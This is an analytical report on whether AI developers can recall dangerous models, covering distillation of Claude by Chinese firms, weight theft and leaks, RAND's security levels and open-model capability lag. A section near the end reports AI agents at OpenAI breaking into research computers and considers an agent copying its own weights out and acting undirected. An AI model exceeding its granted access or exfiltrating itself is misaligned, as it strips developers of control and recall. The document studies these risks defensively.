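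One of the government's accusations looks doubtful. In July, the White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios said that Moonshot had distilled Fable 5 to develop its Kimi K3 model. Johnson (2026), in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*, notes that Kratsios did not explain how the government knew this. Fable 5 had been available for less than four days in June and three weeks in July, and Kimi K3 was already out. Lambert thinks Fable 5's outputs probably had no effect on Kimi K3. Moonshot could still have distilled older Claude models.

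Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters, and Moonshot did not answer CyberScoop's request for comment on the Kimi K3 claim. China's commerce ministry gave the fullest reply. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), it called the accusations groundless and described distillation as a neutral, common practice that American companies also use. The ministry added that some of those companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models.

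The last point is true of at least one company. Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox* says the American lab Thinking Machines used data from Moonshot's open Kimi K2.5 to begin part of the training of its model Inkling. But Moonshot had published Kimi K2.5, whereas Anthropic forbids such use in its terms and does not sell Claude in China. Critics also accuse Anthropic of hypocrisy. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, recalls that Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over books it had allegedly downloaded from pirate libraries. That weakens Anthropic's moral complaint but doesn't affect whether the student models are dangerous.

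### How much the copying helped

Providers' counts of exchanges indicate how much text a company collected, but not how much its model improved. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Lambert, who helps build the open Olmo models, estimates that Moonshot and MiniMax collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. He thinks that much data could meaningfully improve a model, since Olmo 3 used about 20 billion tokens of comparable data. He expects DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges to have had a negligible effect.

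That judgement seems to conflict with *s1*, where 1,000 examples nearly doubled an exam score. But the student model in *s1* had barely learned to reason at length, while DeepSeek's models already did this well. A small set of examples can bring out an ability that a model almost has, but adds less to one that already uses it.

Lambert also argues that distillation matters less than it used to. It mainly helps at the start of the later stages of training, or when a company enters an unfamiliar field such as advanced physics. Much of the improvement after that comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on tasks and learns from its own attempts. Another model's answers cannot replace this practice. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, likewise thinks the effect of distilling frontier models "has been oversold". Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI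 labs distill* predicts that losing access would be a temporary setback, felt most by independent labs without a large technology company's data.

The controlled experiments are better evidence of what distillation can do, because researchers knew the student's score before and after, or trained a second student without the teacher's reasoning. But most of the students were small, and their tests were narrow. The providers' counts of exchanges concern real competitors and frontier models, but nobody outside those companies knows which exchanges went into which model. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* argues for sanctions but concedes that the gain is difficult to measure from outside. To measure it, an accused company would have to train the same model twice, with and without Claude's answers, and publish both results.

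Until someone does, the agencies' description of distillation as the core of Chinese strategy goes beyond the public evidence. Alibaba's alleged total is 36 times the number of examples DeepSeek used to train the models it distilled from R1, so distillation could plausibly have helped Alibaba a good deal. How far these companies would have got without distillation depends on the progress they were making on their own.

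### Why a recall leaves the student in place

Closing a customer's account stops the customer from collecting more answers, but the customer keeps the answers it has collected and any model it has trained on them. Even if the developer withdrew the original model (the teacher) from everyone or deleted its weights, the model trained on its answers (the student) would work exactly as before. The stored answers can also train later students, which can become teachers themselves. If a company publishes the student's weights, no single party can recall that model.

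This may already have happened to Anthropic. The open model that most limited the value of recalling Fable 5 in June was Kimi K2.7, made by one of the companies Anthropic had accused four months earlier. Claude's answers may have been used to train this substitute, but nobody has shown that they were.

In the earlier calculation of recall's value, distillation lowers the share of harm for which people have no substitute. If it cut that share from 0.6 to 0.3, f would fall from about 0.43 to 0.22, no matter how quickly the developer acted or how well it guarded its own copies.

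Withdrawing a model quickly helps if the developer acts before anyone has collected enough answers, but there may be little time. The alleged Alibaba campaign averaged 640,000 exchanges a day over 45 days. At that rate, a company could collect as many examples as *s1* used in under three minutes, and as many as DeepSeek used for R1's students in 30 hours. Three days of access, roughly what the public had to Fable 5 before the June shutdown, would yield 1.9 million exchanges. Many would be useless for training, and the company would still have to build the student, which takes much longer, but withdrawing the teacher during that time would not stop the work.

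Distillation therefore requires a different response from most dangers that a developer discovers after release. From the first day of ordinary service, the developer has to limit how much the model's outputs reveal.

### What developers do to prevent it

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that the amount of data distillers obtain from Claude has fallen by about 90% to 99%. According to the paper, the company restricts access to Claude's reasoning, uses classifiers to block attempts to extract it, and makes repeated attempts more expensive. It has also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after an attack began.

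The reduction is large, but it measures reasoning data, not the ability of the resulting student models. If the same reduction applied to the 28.8 million exchanges in the Alibaba letter, between 288,000 and 2.9 million would remain. That could matter a good deal to a company entering a new field, but much less to one that wants to copy all of Claude's abilities.

The defences also inconvenience honest customers. Some developers have to rework their software, and customers pay for blocked requests even when the classifier was wrong, though Anthropic puts the rate of false alarms below 0.1%. The company has turned away trillions of tokens of paying traffic and calls the lost revenue meaningful. This loss makes its concern more credible, although it also benefits commercially from keeping its models' best abilities away from competitors.

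An earlier measure shows how such defences can damage trust. Fable 5 launched with safeguards against some requests about developing frontier language models, and users could not tell when these had changed an answer. WinBuzzer's *Anthropic makes Claude Fable guardrails visible* (2026) reports that Anthropic apologised within days and promised to notify users and send flagged requests to Claude Opus 4.8. A researcher who unknowingly gets a degraded answer may draw the wrong conclusion about the model, so visible safeguards seem better, even if they also alert distillers.

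Anthropic cannot solve the problem alone, because a distiller that finds Claude too well defended can switch to another company's model. The NSA, FBI and CISA recommend that providers share intelligence, in addition to detecting distillation campaigns and altering responses to suspected distillers, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. Competitors that coordinate their security may worry about breaking antitrust law. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) supports a proposed bill to protect such cooperation when it is legitimate.

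### Laws and sanctions

The US government has so far done more to condemn distillation than to penalise it. In a memo on April 23, 2026, the White House accused mostly Chinese actors of industrial-scale copying, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). It promised to share information with companies and explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable. Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, mocked the promise to "explore" and reported that in June, to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing, the administration dropped a plan to put more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, on the Entity List. American suppliers need a licence to sell controlled technology to companies on that list.

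Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*, found that the US government had not put any company on the Entity List for distillation by mid-October. It had added Zhipu, the company behind Z.AI, in January 2025, but for helping China's military. China has threatened countermeasures if Washington acts against its AI companies over distillation. Just Security suggests starting with the Entity List and moving to financial sanctions only if the copying continues. Prosecution looks less promising because the defendants would be in China and it is unclear whether a model's answers count as trade secrets.

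Several proposals are before Congress. In mid-November, Hansen (2026) was still urging the government to pass the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*. Two House members introduced the AI Cyber Defense Act in October. It would have the government's standards institute, NIST, write voluntary guidance against distillation by entities from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Johnson (2026) points out in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* that NIST would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from ordinary sharing between open models. Guidance might help smaller providers catch up with Anthropic's defences, but like the Entity List, it would do nothing about student models that already exist.

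One proposal, Section 1651 of the Senate's annual defence bill, does address existing student models. It would bar the Defense Department from using models by DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and other Chinese companies, as well as models substantially derived from them through distillation or further training. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that congressional leaders had not released the bill's final text by December 4, and that the provisions they had reportedly agreed on concern chips. Even if Section 1651 survives, it will restrict only the Defense Department, and anyone else who has downloaded a student model could go on using it.

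## Theft and leaks of model weights

Someone who steals a model's weights gets all of its abilities, including those the developer had put behind filters, whereas a company that distils a hosted model usually gets only some of them. No theft of a leading model's weights is publicly known. But two developers have lost control of weights they had shared, and many security experts doubt that any AI company could keep out a determined foreign intelligence service.

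### What a thief gets

Weights are an attractive target because a thief avoids the expense of training, according to RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Training reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Besides the weights, a thief needs only the model's architecture, which is the structure of calculations that the weights fit into, and the hardware to run the model. RAND thought a thief might be able to work out the architecture from the weights, and put the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

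Once weights are stolen, closing the hosted service does not stop the thief from using them. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that a thief could strip out the safeguards and redistribute an unrestricted version at scale. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) add in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that weights can reveal some of the methods behind a model, so stealing them may also help the thief build the next model.

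If a spy agency steals a model and keeps it to itself, the developer can't recall the agency's copy but can still withdraw the model from everyone else. However, the agency can make as many copies as it likes, and anyone who holds one can put it on the internet. The cost of hardware will stop some criminals from running a large model, but it is a much smaller obstacle for a government.

### Leaks by people with permission

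Meta announced its first LLaMA model in February 2023 and gave the weights to researchers who applied for them. In early March somebody posted the files online, presumably an approved researcher or someone who had got the files from one. Meta could not get them back. That July it published the next version, Llama 2, for anyone to download.

In the second leak, a model called Miqu appeared on the internet forum 4chan in January 2024. Some users suspected that Mistral had released it covertly, because the company often put out models without announcement. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked it, VentureBeat reports. It was an old model that Mistral had built on Llama 2 to start working with a few customers quickly. Even so, The Decoder reports that in most early tests it equalled or beat Mixtral, Mistral's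 strongest open model at the time. On one benchmark it beat every language model except GPT-4.

Mistral had put a watermark in the file, a hidden mark that can help identify where a copy came from. This may deter some customers from leaking a model, but it doesn't stop a leaked copy from working. The leaked version stored the weights at reduced precision, so it needed less memory to run.

Both leaks apparently began with people whom the developer had trusted with a copy, so each new holder adds some risk. If each holder had a 1% chance of leaking the weights in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak among 50 holders that year would be 39%. RAND advises developers to gather all copies of the weights on a small number of monitored systems, and warns that one poorly protected copy can undo otherwise comprehensive security. A developer that supplies the weights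 to several cloud partners and governments instead puts more copies on more systems.

The LLaMA and Mistral leaks are an imperfect comparison for today's shared deployments. Meta and Mistral gave recipients files they could copy and use freely, whereas a sealed appliance at a customer's site should give its owner only an encrypted file. A cloud partner can also restrict access to a few of its staff. The chance of a leak from any one holder is therefore probably lower than it was for LLaMA, but today's models are far more valuable, so more people have a reason to steal or leak them.

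### Thefts that nobody notices

Meta and Mistral soon learned that they had lost control of their models. A public leak gives more people access to a model than a secret theft, but it also lets people adjust. Software companies can hurry to repair flaws that the model might be used to find, and governments can stop counting on a recall. After a secret theft, the developer still believes it can withdraw the model, so it may take more risks with the release. It may also store its next model on the same compromised computers.

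After a theft, a recall could even do more harm than good. In the earlier illustrative calculation, a flawed model had 200 units of harm still to come, and harmless users would lose 45 units if it were withdrawn. If the developer controls every copy and nobody has a substitute, a recall has a net benefit of 155 units. But if 80% of the remaining harm would come from a thief's copy, the recall prevents only 40 units and leaves people 5 units worse off. A developer unaware of the theft would switch the model off, expecting a net benefit of 155 units. If it knew, it might keep the model available to defenders.

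This mistake would matter most in cyber defence. When Anthropic withdrew Mythos 5 in June 2026, allied countries lost some of their ability to protect their computer systems. There is no public evidence that a hostile government held a copy, but if one had, the recall would have weakened the defenders and left the attacker's model running.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, and no confirmed case appears to have become public since. Intruders have reached other parts of AI companies, including Microsoft's email systems. A 2023 intrusion at OpenAI became public only through press reports the following year, and OpenAI had not confirmed the details when ITPro published *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach*.

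The lack of known thefts is only weak evidence that none has happened. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of attacks they knew of by well-resourced states had never become public. RAND also notes that such intruders usually go undiscovered for years. If there was a 30% chance that some government had already stolen a leading model's weights, and only one such theft in ten would have become public by now, hearing of no thefts should lower the estimate only to about 28%. The lack of reports is much better evidence against another public leak, because a model that anyone can download is hard to miss.

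Developers do not always notice problems on their own systems either. In April 2026 an outsider told Anthropic that people were misusing access to its models. The company confirmed that a few contractors at data-labelling firms had obtained an API key and used models outside their assigned work, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The models included Mythos Preview, then among Anthropic's most capable, which the contractors could use for about two weeks without the filters that block dangerous biology requests.

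Anthropic was able to contain the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it because the contractors had only hosted access and nobody had taken the weights. If the contractors had copied the weights, the same response would have come two weeks too late. The case also suggests that closing off access quickly does little good if the developer depends on an outside tip to learn of the problem.

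Some researchers are trying to make thefts slower and easier to detect. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes a scheme meant to lengthen a covert theft from minutes or hours to days or years. Because weights are large, limiting how fast data can leave a system can slow a theft. A terabyte of weights takes about 17 minutes to copy at a gigabyte per second, but about three years at ten kilobytes per second. Some of the experts RAND interviewed thought such limits extremely useful, while others thought they would fail to stop thieves and would seriously hinder legitimate work.

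### RAND's five security levels

RAND's report defines five security levels by the attackers a system should be able to stop. Each level also includes the requirements of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the protection RAND recommends |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Ordinary commercial security products and access controls |
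| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Industry best practice throughout the company; weights kept only on servers |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Few people with access to the weights; two independent layers of security |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups, which can mount more than 100 a year | Critical protections built into hardware; four independent layers |
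| 5 | Most of the few operations to which the most capable states give top priority | Stored weights on a completely isolated network; eight independent layers |

In 2024, RAND judged Level 5 "currently not possible" and thought reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. It did not think a company using existing products and standard methods could defend any internet-connected system against a determined and capable state.

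A developer can keep a retired model's weights on an isolated network, but a hosted model has to receive requests from customers and send replies. RAND therefore makes an exception to full isolation for models in service, and calls for more research on how to protect them at Level 5. Hosting lets a developer recall a model, but it also keeps the weights on systems that an attacker may be able to reach from outside.

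Level 5 was still a subject for research in 2026. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) draws on US government rules for classified facilities, shielded rooms and cryptographic equipment. In July 2026, *AI Security Priorities* called protection against the most capable attackers one of the hardest problems in AI security. It proposes special hardware to guard weights where confidential computing, the technology behind sealed servers, is not strong enough. In 2024, RAND had recommended developing similar hardware.

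The levels are a useful common language, but they rest on expert judgement. RAND interviewed 32 people, including 14 from frontier AI companies who knew the companies well but also had an interest in how much security outsiders would consider adequate. The interviewees rated how feasible 38 kinds of attack were for different attackers, and most commented on only a minority of them. RAND describes the scores as rough averages. It also searched for real examples of each kind of attack and found them for the vast majority, though usually against systems other than AI.

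The experts agreed strongly on the first two levels but disagreed on the last two. Some thought that the measures for Level 3 would stop every attacker. Others said no system could ever significantly hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. They also disagreed about whether a developer must cut the number of people with access to the weights to a few dozen or fewer. Because their opinions differed so widely, a company could follow every recommendation for Level 4 without knowing whether it was safe from the attackers listed for that level in the table.

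The scores also describe attackers as they were in 2024. A criminal group with a model as good at hacking as Mythos 5 might be able to do things that RAND expected only of states. Defenders can use such models too, and nobody has shown whether they help more in stealing weights or in protecting them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues still used the five levels for weights in their 2026 report.

### What developers say about their own security

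A developer that promises a standard of security is stating a goal, and outsiders can seldom check whether the developer has met it. In May 2025, Anthropic activated a set of protections called ASL-3, partly to prevent theft of its weights. The standard aimed to protect against criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, ordinary insiders and broad state hacking campaigns. It did not cover sophisticated insiders, who might include some people at a cloud partner with access to the machines running Claude.

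Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in early 2026 and updated it in May. The rewritten policy requires protection against insiders, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. It also recommends that the whole industry guard against insiders up to and including the chief executive, and refers to RAND's Level 4. Level 4 appears in these industry recommendations, which are separate from Anthropic's own plans, so Anthropic is not claiming to have reached it.

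Other developers also tie security to what their models can do. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Google DeepMind's framework refers to RAND's Levels 2, 3 and 4, and OpenAI's requires security controls for models with "High" capabilities. For a model in OpenAI's top category, "Critical", the company would have to halt development until its safeguards and security met a stricter standard. Some developers have made no public commitments on security.

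In *Security*, an undated talk on data centres and model weights published by the research organisation FAR.AI, an outside expert estimated that most frontier developers were finishing Level 2 and moving into Level 3, and that a few of the most advanced might be starting on Level 4. The speaker acknowledged that this is an informed guess, since no developer publicly states its level, and some companies may have improved since.

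If the guess is roughly right, a leading developer can probably keep its weights from most hackers, but should not count on keeping them from a state that makes a serious effort. The developer could still use recall to take a model away from ordinary criminals, who usually depend on hosted access. It would have much less reason to expect recall to work against Chinese or Russian intelligence services. The US government cited users of that kind when it forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

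The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that companies could make some security improvements fairly quickly if they coordinated, but that securing buildings and the supply of hardware would probably take years. Governments have classified intelligence about attackers that companies lack. A government could share it, and could test a developer's defences without publishing the results. RAND's analysis mostly assumes that the attacker is a foreign state, but it warns that weights are considerably harder to protect in countries whose own intelligence services use state power against targets at home.

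Governments could also require companies to disclose thefts. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework*, a policy proposal from June 2026, counts unauthorised removal of a model's weights as a critical safety incident, even if no one has yet used them to do harm. Prompt disclosure would let other companies and governments know when they can no longer rely on a recall, but it would not help with thefts that the developer has missed.

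### Guarding weights from the models themselves

Developers also have to secure weights against the AI systems they run. In July 2026, AI agents reached parts of OpenAI's research computers after the company missed earlier warning signs, according to *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (International Business Times, 2026) and *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026).

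RAND's third level reduces the danger from insiders partly by limiting how many people can reach the weights. This limit leaves much of the risk in place at a company where AI agents write code and run experiments, because an agent with access to internal systems is also an insider, and a company may run thousands of them at once. If an agent copied its own weights to a computer outside the company, its developer could no longer recall that copy, just as if a person had stolen it. The copy might also keep acting without anyone directing it.

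Limiting agents' access is easier than limiting people's in one respect, because the developer decides which tools and accounts each agent gets. An agent also doesn't need access to its own weights, since the developer can have it run commands on a machine kept separate from the one that computes its replies. But agents that help train or repair models may need to work on the systems that hold weights, and the developer then has to choose between their usefulness and its custody of the model.

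## How soon others can build an equivalent model

A rival can match a hosted model without stealing its weights or training on its outputs. It needs chips, data, skilled staff and a good idea of how the first developer built the model. Developers can keep the details of their methods secret for a while, but once a method has spread, withdrawing the model doesn't make the method secret again.

### How training methods spread

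In September 2024 OpenAI previewed o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI kept the training details secret but announced that the model improved with more reinforcement learning and more time to think. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, which rivalled o1 at a thirtieth of the cost, according to *Open-weight models*, a list of findings from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. DeepSeek was presumably working on similar ideas already, but it learned from OpenAI's announcement that they would work, and it would still have known this if OpenAI had withdrawn o1 that October.

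DeepSeek published its method along with the weights. A good paper saves other teams months of failed experiments, and published weights save even more time because those teams can start from a finished model. By August 2025, developers had shared over 160,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen and 140,000 derived from Meta's Llama, according to AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025).

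Employees who change jobs take unpublished know-how with them, such as which promising ideas failed. Dan Wang says in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* that higher pay and better access to computing power draw many Chinese researchers to American labs. For now this probably helps the United States more than China, but some of these researchers may return to China, and others will move between American companies. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, does not enforce most contracts that bar employees from joining a competitor.

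A recall protects people from an ability only until the first rival offers it, so the number of capable rivals matters too. When CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, it noted that a growing number of Chinese companies were reaching the open-weight frontier.

### Measuring the lag

Capability lag is the time a given class of rivals takes to reach a level of ability after a leading model has reached it. To measure it, researchers give many models the same tests, combine each model's results into one score, and find when a leading model first reached the rival's score.

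The rival models that matter most for recall are open ones, because nobody can withdraw them. Some researchers compare American models with Chinese ones rather than closed models with open ones. The best open models are Chinese, so the two comparisons give similar results, but they can differ because some Chinese models are closed. Alibaba, for example, offers Qwen 3.6 Plus only as a hosted service.

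Epoch AI found that open models lagged closed ones by an average of four months between January 1 and May 28, 2026. For each day, its researchers looked for the last date on which the leading model had not been significantly better than that day's best open model. Because the scores are uncertain, they recalculated them many times from random resamples of the test results, and counted the open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the resamples. This is a lenient standard, and the average lag was six months when the open model's best-estimate score had to be higher. An earlier Epoch study put the average at three months between January 2023 and October 2025.

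CAISI (2026) estimated the abilities of 35 models from 16 benchmarks in five fields, and found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April, performed about as well as GPT-5 had eight months earlier. It used a method from school testing, with models as the students and tasks as the exam questions. The method assumes that a model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)), and finds the values of θ and δ that best fit the results.

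On CAISI's scale, each 400-point increase multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, and GPT-5.5, then the best model tested, scored 1,260. GPT-5.5's odds were therefore about 14 times as high. On tasks that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed 93% of the time.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in July 2026, covers only hacking and puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. In October, Epoch AI put the lag in cyber abilities at six to seven months. Wang says American labs lead Chinese ones by six to nine months, but doesn't explain how he got the figure.

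### One model, several lags

Researchers can disagree widely about the same model. The Chinese company Z.ai released its open model GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026, and several groups compared it with earlier closed models. These comparisons include CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) and yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), which bases its calculation on a public index compiled by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis.

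| Who compared | Tests | Closed model with similar results | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai itself | Standard coding benchmarks | Between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 | 2 months or less |
| yaroslavvb | Index of difficult benchmarks | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| UK AISI | 70 short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI | Hacking benchmarks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI | Overall ability | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
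| UK AISI | Long attacks on simulated networks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

Part of the spread comes from tests that have become too easy. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97% on one mathematics exam that CAISI gave it, and GPT-5.5 scored 100%. Scores this close to the maximum can hardly separate models that differ greatly on harder work.

Developers can also tune a model to well-known tests. GLM-5.2 scored 75% on SWE-bench Verified, a public test of software repair, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 79%. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which models rewrite programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. Epoch AI thinks open models do worse on private tests because their developers work harder to raise public scores. PortBench may just be a harder test, but DeepSeek V4 Pro shows a similar pattern. On benchmarks that DeepSeek chose, the model was about two months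 behind instead of eight.

The private tests seem more trustworthy than the developers' own figures, even though CAISI belongs to a government that wants American models to look strong. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, and UK AISI independently found the same four-month lag on short hacking tasks.

How close a rival model seems depends as much on the ability tested as on the quality of the test. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on July 16, beat Claude Fable 5 in a ranking of front-end coding, which covers the visible parts of websites and apps. That result was one reason for the headline of Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). A week later, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found the model far behind at hacking. In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared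 with 28.5 for the best American models. It never gained full control when asked to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs Chrome's web pages, while the best models did so in about 20 cases.

A developer deciding whether a recall is worthwhile needs to know how long others will take to match the model's dangerous ability, which may be much longer or shorter than the lag on a general index. Withdrawing Fable 5 in July would have done little to limit access to good front-end coding, but it could have meaningfully limited access to exploit-writing.

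### What the lag leaves out

A measured lag shows how long rivals took to match older models, so it may be a poor guide after a sudden advance. UK AISI saw some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since its testing began when Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 appeared in April 2026. It warns that its figures do not predict when open models will make the same jump.

Developers also hold back some of their best models, so others lag further behind a company's internal models than behind its public ones. This longer lag matters less for recall, because a model that is never released doesn't need to be recalled, and the time others take to match a released model is counted from its release date.

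Some of the lag between open and closed models is also deliberate. AI Frontiers notes that OpenAI approved its open model gpt-oss partly because it was weaker than GPT-5, which came out two days later. Meta, citing safety, suggested that it might keep its most capable models closed. If either company published its best model, the lag could disappear immediately.

A model's usefulness to attackers depends on its safeguards as well as its ability. When CAISI tested the ability of the American models, it turned off their outer safeguards, which ordinary customers can't do. GLM-5.2 agreed to all ten of the exploit-writing tasks it was given, and anyone who downloads it can remove its remaining refusals. A criminal who can't get past the filters on a stronger hosted model may already find GLM-5.2 more useful.

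An equivalent model may also be cheaper to use. A full attempt at UK AISI's simulated network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. More attempts can't always make up for a weaker model, but at these prices an attacker could make about 70 with DeepSeek's model for the cost of one with Opus.

Open models can already do serious damage. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, could exploit Firefox flaws before users received the fixes. Firefox's developers publish the code for a security fix before they ship it in an update, and GLM-5.3 worked backwards from that code to write attacks for six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. The attacks needed only a single click from the victim. Recalling a hosted model could not take this ability away from attackers.

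### From months to abilities

How much a six-month lag protects people depends on how much models improve in that time. METR, which evaluates AI models, measures progress by time horizon. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (METR, 2026) found that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months.

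At that rate, a model six months ahead can handle tasks about 3.2 times as long (2^(6/3.6)). If the leading model can do tasks that take a person 27 hours, a model six months behind can do tasks that take a person about eight and a half hours. The ratio is about 2.2 for a four-month lag and 4.7 for an eight-month lag.

Progress in hacking may be slower. The Decoder describes a study by Lyptus Research in which time horizons for offensive cyber tasks had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, and open models trailed the leading models by about 5.7 months. Open models could therefore handle attacks about half as long.

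Faster progress makes a lag of a given length more valuable at any one moment, because the rival's model is further behind and so a worse substitute. But it does not give defenders more time. In six months, open models will probably have reached the level that worried people, and the leading models will be more dangerous still.

### Falling costs and the leaders' advantage

The lag exists partly because leading developers spend more on training. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why others keep catching up with past models while the leaders stay in front. In their model, an investment of i dollars buys an amount of computation f_h(i), which depends on the price and speed of chips. Training methods turn that computation into performance:

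p = f_a(f_h(i))

As chips get cheaper and methods improve, an actor can reach a fixed level of performance for less money, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. An actor that keeps spending the same amount gets a better model, which they call the performance effect. The leaders also benefit from the performance effect, so falling costs let more actors match older models without removing the leaders' advantage.

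Suppose the cost of reaching a fixed ability falls threefold a year, and a follower has a tenth of the leader's budget. The follower can afford the leader's present ability once the cost has fallen tenfold, which takes ln 10 / ln 3, or about 2.1 years. If the follower's budget also triples every year, the ratio of cost to budget falls ninefold a year, and the follower needs only about one year.

The leader will have improved by then. If its budget also triples each year, the follower stays one year behind. If only the leader's budget grows, the follower falls further behind and would need 3.1 years to match what the leader achieves a year from now. Pilz and colleagues say large investors have raised their spending much faster than others.

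This arithmetic assumes that the follower learns of each better method immediately. If it learns six months late, it needs six more months with a fixed budget, or three more months if its budget triples. Keeping methods secret can therefore lengthen the lag, but by less than the time they stay secret if the follower's budget is growing quickly.

A threefold yearly fall in training cost fits one of the examples Pilz and colleagues give. GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic said it could match GPT-3's performance for a tenth of the price, a 3.2-fold fall per year. The cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, or at least 3.8-fold per year.

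These rates are old, and data on recent models suggest that followers can now catch up faster. Epoch AI estimates that training took 6.6 × 10^25 operations for GPT-5 and 9.7 × 10^24 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which CAISI found to be about as capable. DeepSeek's model came out eight and a half months later and took roughly a seventh of the computation. If that were the general trend, the computation needed to match a given model would be falling about 15-fold a year, and a developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power would need ten months to catch up to the leader's current model.

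That is almost certainly too fast to be a general rate. It rests on one pair of models, Epoch calls its GPT-5 figure speculative, and neither figure includes the computation used for failed experiments. DeepSeek may also have had unusually good methods or benefited from distillation. Still, the comparison is a reason not to count on the two years that the older rate implies.

Pilz and colleagues add that a leader's advantage shrinks where performance has a ceiling. Computers have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a better digit reader has little value. Some dangerous abilities may have a similar threshold. Once an open model is good enough to guide somebody through making a dangerous pathogen, having a leading model that is better at the same task doesn't protect anyone. In computer security, the leader's model can still help because defenders can use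 it to repair flaws before attackers find them with a weaker model. Biology may favour attackers much more than computer security does.

### The gap in computing power

According to Wang, the United States has about seven times as much computing power for AI as China. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the ratio at nine to one.

*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images to study a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centres in China. Cottier and Bye counted and measured the cooling units on the roofs to estimate how much heat the buildings could shed, and from that how much power the computers inside could use. Visible vapour and blurred fans suggested that three of the four main buildings were running. They used Huawei's estimated sales to work out which chips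 the buildings probably contained.

The estimated capacity was equivalent to 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90% confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000. This is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, which is the largest in the world. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects growth to 141,000 H100 equivalents in early 2028.

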